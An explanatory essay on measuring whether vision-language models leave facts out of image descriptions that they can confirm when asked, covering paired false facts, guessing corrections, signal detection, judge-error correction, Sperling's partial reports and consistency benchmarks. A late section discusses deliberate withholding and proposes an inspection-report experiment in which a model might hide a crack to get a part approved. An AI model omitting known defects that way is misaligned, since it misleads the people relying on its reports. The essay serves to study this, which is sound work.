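To find out whether a model leaves out facts that it can confirm, a tester has to ask about the same facts that the description could have mentioned. Many of the earlier results are hard to interpret because of how researchers chose the facts or treated silence. The following order avoids most of these problems:

1. Fix the facts before seeing any output. People list what is true in each image and decide what a good description should include for a given purpose. A list taken from the model's own descriptions would lack everything it never mentions.
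2. Match each true fact with a false one. "There is a red cup on the table" could go with "There is a red bowl on the table". Both should be about equally likely in a kitchen, so that a model without the image can't tell which is true.
3. Get the description first, in a conversation that contains only the image and a general request.
4. Ask about each fact in a new conversation with the same image, with true and false facts in random order.
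5. Mark each fact as stated, contradicted or unmentioned in the description. The person or reader model doing this shouldn't see the model's answers.
6. Repeat the descriptions and the questions several times.
7. Publish a table that pairs the mark for each fact with the answer to the question about it.

*System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* notes that the bias towards "yes" appears in a wide variety of binary tasks, so a test on any subject needs the false facts. Separate conversations matter because a question reveals what the tester cares about, and a model that can see its own description may copy its answer from it.

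The three marks distinguish descriptions that omit a fact from those that contradict it. If the only cup in the kitchen is red, "a blue cup" contradicts that fact, while "a cup" omits the colour. The verdicts in ConBench and some of those in CaptionQA did not separate the two cases.

Repeated descriptions separate facts that a model never includes from those it sometimes includes. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of including each of 100 facts in a description. One description will omit about 70 of them, but five independent descriptions will together omit only about 17 (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

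### An invented example

Suppose the list has 1,000 true facts. The descriptions state 600, contradict 50 and omit 350. When asked, the model answers "yes" to 280 of the 350 omitted facts, but it also answers "yes" to 105 of the 350 false statements matched with them.

The 280 therefore include some guesses. Hill and Windmann (2014), in *Examining Event-Related Potential (ERP) Correlates of Decision Bias in Recognition Memory Judgments*, describe a standard way to remove them, which psychologists use when people judge whether they have seen a word before. It assumes that the model either recognises whether a fact is true or false, with probability P, or guesses "yes" with probability B. The rates of "yes" to true facts (H) and to false facts (F) are then

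H = P + (1 − P) × B

F = (1 − P) × B

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives P = H − F = 80% − 30% = 50%. On this account, the model recognised about 175 of the omitted facts. It guessed on the other 175 and answered "yes" to 60% of them, which accounts for the remaining 105 "yes" answers.

The calculation assumes that the model recognises false facts as false just as often as it recognises true facts as true. If it never recognises a false fact, then it guesses "yes" 30% of the time, and the correction becomes

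P = 1 − (1 − H) / (1 − F) = 1 − 0.20 / 0.70 ≈ 0.71

That is 250 facts instead of 175. Alternatively, the model may recognise none of the true facts, reject 62.5% of the false ones and say "yes" to 80% of everything else. This also produces rates of 80% and 30%, and could happen if many of the false facts were implausible enough to reject without looking at the image. The two rates are therefore compatible with anything from 0 to 250 recognised facts. *Divergent modes of episodic organization underlie whether emotional learning enhances memory*, a study of human memory, also warns that different mixtures of recognition and guessing can produce the same difference between the two rates.

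Signal detection theory drops the idea that a fact is either recognised or not. It treats evidence as a matter of degree and assumes that the model says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses it for questions about whether two photographs show the same individual animal. Its two measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

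Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. The value d′ measures how well the model separates true from false, and c measures its bias, which is negative when the model prefers "yes". In the example, d′ is 1.37 and c is −0.16. Without the bias, the model would be right about 75% of the time. The theory treats recognition as a matter of degree, so it gives no count of recognised facts.

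A second prompt can help to choose between these models. Suppose a stricter wording makes the model say "yes" to only 10% of the false facts, without changing how well it recognises anything:

| Assumption | Omitted facts recognised | Predicted "yes" to true facts under the stricter wording |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises true and false facts equally often | 175 | 60% |
| Never recognises a false fact | 250 | 74% |
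| Evidence is a matter of degree | No count | 53% |

Some evidence supports the last assumption. In *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of text models, attempts to change the models' response bias mainly moved the threshold and left their ability to discriminate roughly unchanged. The threshold depended on the prompt as well as the model, so a tester has to use the same prompt for true and false facts. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold* reports an experiment in which seven mice had to detect dim flashes. Estimates based on d′ did not depend on how often a mouse responded without a flash, while estimates based on the correction that gives 250 did. Hill and Windmann note that memory researchers still disagree about which type of model fits people better. An estimate of 175 is reasonable, but only if the tester states the assumption behind it.

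Sampling error matters less here. The 95% interval around 175 runs from about 153 to 197 if the answers are independent. Answers about the same image rarely are, so a tester should calculate the interval by resampling whole images.

### What if the reader misses a stated fact?

Suppose the reader wrongly marks 5% of the facts in the descriptions as unmentioned but makes no other mistakes. The 600 facts it found are then 95% of the real total, so the descriptions state 600 / 0.95 ≈ 632 facts. About 32 of the 350 facts that seemed to be missing were therefore stated. If the model answers "yes" to all 32, that leaves 248 "yes" answers to 318 omitted facts, or 78%. Subtracting 30 percentage points leaves 48% of 318, so the estimate falls from 175 to about 153.

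Readers can also find facts that aren't in the text. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that corrects for both errors:

real share = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of facts that the reader marks as stated, q₁ is the share of stated facts that it finds, and q₀ is the share of unstated facts that it correctly leaves unmarked. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula by splitting p into correct and false marks. If the reader in the example also marks 2% of unstated facts as stated, the real total is about 624 instead of 632.

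To estimate these error rates, people have to check some of the descriptions themselves. If they check 100 stated facts and find that the reader missed 5, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%. Across that range, the descriptions could state between 13 and 76 of the facts marked as missing.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula becomes unstable when the reader is weak. If q₁ is 0.70 and q₀ is 0.60, a one-point error in p shifts the result by more than three points. Using the same error rates for several models also assumes that the reader makes mistakes equally often on all of them, which is doubtful if one model writes long paragraphs and another writes lists.

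### Two models with the same averages

The table adds some more invented numbers. Model A is the one from the example, and model B has the same number of stated, contradicted and omitted facts:

| In the descriptions | True facts | "Yes" from model A | "Yes" from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 600 | 590 | 500 |
| Contradicted | 50 | 20 | 45 |
| Omitted | 350 | 280 | 345 |
| Total | 1,000 | 890 | 890 |

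Both models confirm 89% of the facts and state 60%, so the averages show the same gap of 29 points. But model B answers "no" about 100 facts that its descriptions state, compared with 10 for model A. So model B often has the problem that Wu and Latecki found with the frisbee and the dress. In the averages, these cases cancel out some of the facts that the model confirms but doesn't describe.

Even an item-level table doesn't show which 175 of model A's 280 "yes" answers come from recognition. To identify which facts the model recognizes, a tester can require more than one correct answer for each, as Vo and colleagues did in their recognition check.

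### Sperling's partial reports

Psychologists faced a similar problem when measuring how much a person sees in a glance. Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, showed five people cards with letters, and sometimes numbers, for a twentieth of a second. When they had to write down the whole card, they got about 4.3 symbols right on average, even when the card had 12. People in such experiments often insisted they had seen more than they could report.

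To test this, Sperling showed cards with three rows of four symbols and asked for only one row. A high, middle or low tone indicated which row to write down. It sounded just after the card had disappeared, so nobody could prepare for a particular row. People got about three of the four symbols right. Because the choice of row was random, Sperling could treat it as a sample of the whole card:

symbols available = share of the row correct × symbols on the card ≈ 0.76 × 12 ≈ 9.1

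This is more than twice the number in the full reports, and Sperling considered it a lower bound. When the tone came a second later, people got only 38% of the row right, which corresponds to about 4.6 symbols, so most of the extra information had disappeared.

The same reasoning applies to a paired test. If a tester checks only 70 of the 350 omitted facts, chosen at random, along with their false partners, rates of 80% and 30% still give an estimate of 175, but the 95% interval widens to about 125 to 225.

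Sperling also found that when a tone signaled people to report only the letters or only the numbers on a card with both, they did just 0.2 symbols better than in a full report. So one question can fail to bring out information that a different question would reveal.

People also did worse when the task was longer. On cards with two rows of four letters, they got 90% of a row right when they had to write only that row, but only 69% of that row when they had to write the other one afterwards. Models may have similar trouble with long lists of questions, which is a reason to ask about one fact per conversation.

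The analogy with models is limited because a model usually still has the image in its context when the question comes. Sperling's card was gone when the tone sounded, so people must have retained the extra symbols in some form. For a closer parallel, researchers could let an open model process the image and some neutral text, then block its attention to the image tokens before asking the question.

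Sperling's tone also revealed nothing about the letters, whereas "Is there a red cup?" mentions the object being tested. "What is at the edge of the table?" is more like the tone. Sperling's participants also knew that they had to report every symbol and guess when they weren't sure. "Describe this image" doesn't require either, so an omission doesn't show that the model has reached the limit of what it can report.

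### Explanations and controls

If a model seems to confirm a fact that its description omits, there are at least eight possible explanations:

| Explanation | Control | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Ask about matched false facts, and ask the same questions with another image | "Yes" is about as common as before |
| A hint in the question | Ask about the place without naming the object | The model doesn't name the object |
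| Judged irrelevance | Give a purpose for which the fact matters | The description now includes it |
| Limited length | Allow more words or ask "What else?" | The fact appears in the added text |
| Loss during long generation | Keep the length the same, but have the model start with that part of the image | The fact appears when its part comes first |
| Biased decision | Reverse the wording and swap the order of the answers | The model affirms both a fact and its opposite, or keeps choosing the same position |
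| Reader error | Have people read a sample of the descriptions | They find the fact in the text |
| Deliberate withholding | Vary only the model's reason to hide the fact | The model omits it more often when it has a reason |

Some of these controls change more than one thing. "I am about to reach across the table" gives the description a purpose, but it also suggests that something may be in the way. The tester should use the same sentence with photographs of empty tables and count how often the model invents a cup. A longer description is also more likely to mention a cup by chance, so the tester must keep the false facts in the test when changing the length.

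A useful control for judged irrelevance is to have people describe the same images for the same purpose. If most of them also leave out the cup, the model's omission is hardly a failure. If most mention it and the other controls have ruled out simpler causes, the model may have misjudged the cup's importance.

Several explanations can be true of the same model. Asking for a longer description might bring out 60 of the missing facts, and stating a purpose might bring out another 40. The tester should apply each control separately and then together, since a fact may appear only when the model has both the space and a reason to mention it.

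### Why a gap can't establish withholding

To withhold a fact deliberately, a model would have to register it while writing the description and leave it out so that the reader doesn't learn it. A gap between answers and descriptions shows neither, because each of the other explanations in the table can also make a model answer "yes" when asked about a fact that seems to be missing from its description.

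Withholding doesn't always create a gap, either. A model trying to hide the cup might leave it out of the description and also deny it when asked, so the two replies would agree.

An experiment that varies the model's reason for hiding something would give better evidence. Suppose a model writes inspection reports on photographs of machine parts. Some parts have both a crack, which would prevent approval, and a harmless scratch that is just as easy to see. In half of the trials, the instructions say that the model's task succeeds only if the part is approved. If the model omits the crack more often under these instructions but mentions the scratch just as often, report length and poor recognition are unlikely explanations. The model should also confirm the crack when asked about it under neutral instructions. Even then, it might have interpreted the approval instructions as a request to leave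 out defects, so the experiment would show selective omission but not whose aim it served.

Written reasoning can supply part of the missing evidence. In the cases Yan and colleagues found, GPT-4o had clearly detected the problem, but this doesn't show why it left the problem out of its answer. A successful probe is weaker evidence than written reasoning.

### What other consistency checks hold fixed

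Other tests of consistency contain useful controls, though they don't compare questions with descriptions directly. *MM-R3* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, 2024) keeps the image and the meaning of a question fixed and varies the wording. GPT-3.5 reworded each question in three ways, and two answers counted as consistent if they scored above 0.7 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

Asking the identical question four times showed how much the answers vary without rewording. GPT-4o's consistency was 85% with identical questions and 61% with reworded ones, so random variation could account for roughly 15 of the 39 points by which it fell short of full consistency. LLaVA-1.5 was 100% consistent with identical questions, because it was set to always choose the most likely token, but only 48% consistent with reworded ones. Repeating a prompt under such settings doesn't measure how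 stable an answer is. Some of the inconsistency may also be legitimate, since people judged only 93% of a sample of rewordings to have the same meaning as the original.

*CAST* (Dagan, Loginova and Batra, 2025) holds a pair of scenes fixed and varies whether the model receives them as photographs, detailed written descriptions or both. The model first lists similarities between the scenes, then judges whether each of its statements is true. When GPT-4o-mini used the photographs for both steps, it accepted 90% of its first three statements. When it wrote the statements from the photographs but judged them from the text, it accepted 79%. For MiniCPM V2, a small open model, the figures were 91% and 50%.

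Part of this drop comes from omissions. If both photographs show a drain cover and the text doesn't mention one, a model that rejects its earlier statement isn't contradicting what it saw. Dagan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Marking unmentioned facts separately would reveal it.

GPT-4o-mini accepted 99% of its first statements when it worked only from photographs, and it must have accepted about 86% of the next two. Either later statements are less reliable, or the model turns to less obvious similarities once it has named the easy ones.

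A model that calls every statement true would get a perfect score in *CAST*. Adding similarities that hold for a different pair of scenes would expose this bias, as the false facts do in a paired test.

van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, hold the question itself fixed. A model gets it as ordinary text, as a picture of that text, or as a mixture of both. First it has to transcribe the picture, and the main results include only questions that it transcribed without error. The share of questions with the same answer in all three versions ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini.

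The transcription check makes it unlikely that misreading explains the differences. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, for example, transcribed 99% of a set of simple equations correctly, but solved 87% of them as text and 75% as pictures. But the models had to reason and answer within a fixed number of tokens, and answers without the required format counted as wrong. If a model reasons at greater length about a picture, some of its inconsistency could come from the token limit.

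The metric by Gu and colleagues relies on a logical relation: a model's choice among several options should match its yes/no answers about each one. For each option k, they calculate

joint(k) = √[p(yes to k) × (1 − highest p(yes) among the other options)]

consistency(k) = √[p(choosing k) × joint(k)]

The score for a question is the highest value among the options. Suppose a model chooses "three laptops" with probability 0.80. When asked about each option separately, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 for three laptops and 0.60 for two, the strongest alternative. The joint value is √(0.90 × (1 − 0.60)) = 0.60, and the consistency is √(0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 0.69.

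This calculation needs no answer key, so a tester can use it on new images that nobody has labeled. But it doesn't measure whether the model's output is correct, so the score is still 0.69 if the picture shows four laptops.

### Consistently wrong

Agreement between replies can't replace an answer key, because the replies can all share the same mistake. Chou and colleagues asked BLIP-2, an older open model, what copper vessels were made of, wording the question three different ways. It answered "stainless steel" twice and "copper" once. After they trained an added component to make its answers more consistent, it answered "stainless steel" all three times. Its consistency on this question rose from 33% to 100%, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 0%. Across all the reworded questions, consistency rose from 48% to 58%, and accuracy fell slightly, from 25% to 24%.

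Van Sprang and colleagues use two measures that treat such cases differently. The first is consistency, which was 90.7% for GPT-5-mini and includes questions where the model gave the same wrong answer all three times. The second covers only questions that a model answers correctly in at least one version, and is the share of these that it gets wrong in another. This was 8.7% for GPT-5-mini. Neither figure shows how many questions the model got wrong in every version, so both should be reported with its accuracy.

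Consistency can still help decide which answers to trust. Gu and colleagues selected answers whose multiple-choice probability and joint value were both above 0.5. For models with an average consistency above 0.3 on a benchmark, usually more than 80% of the selected answers were correct.
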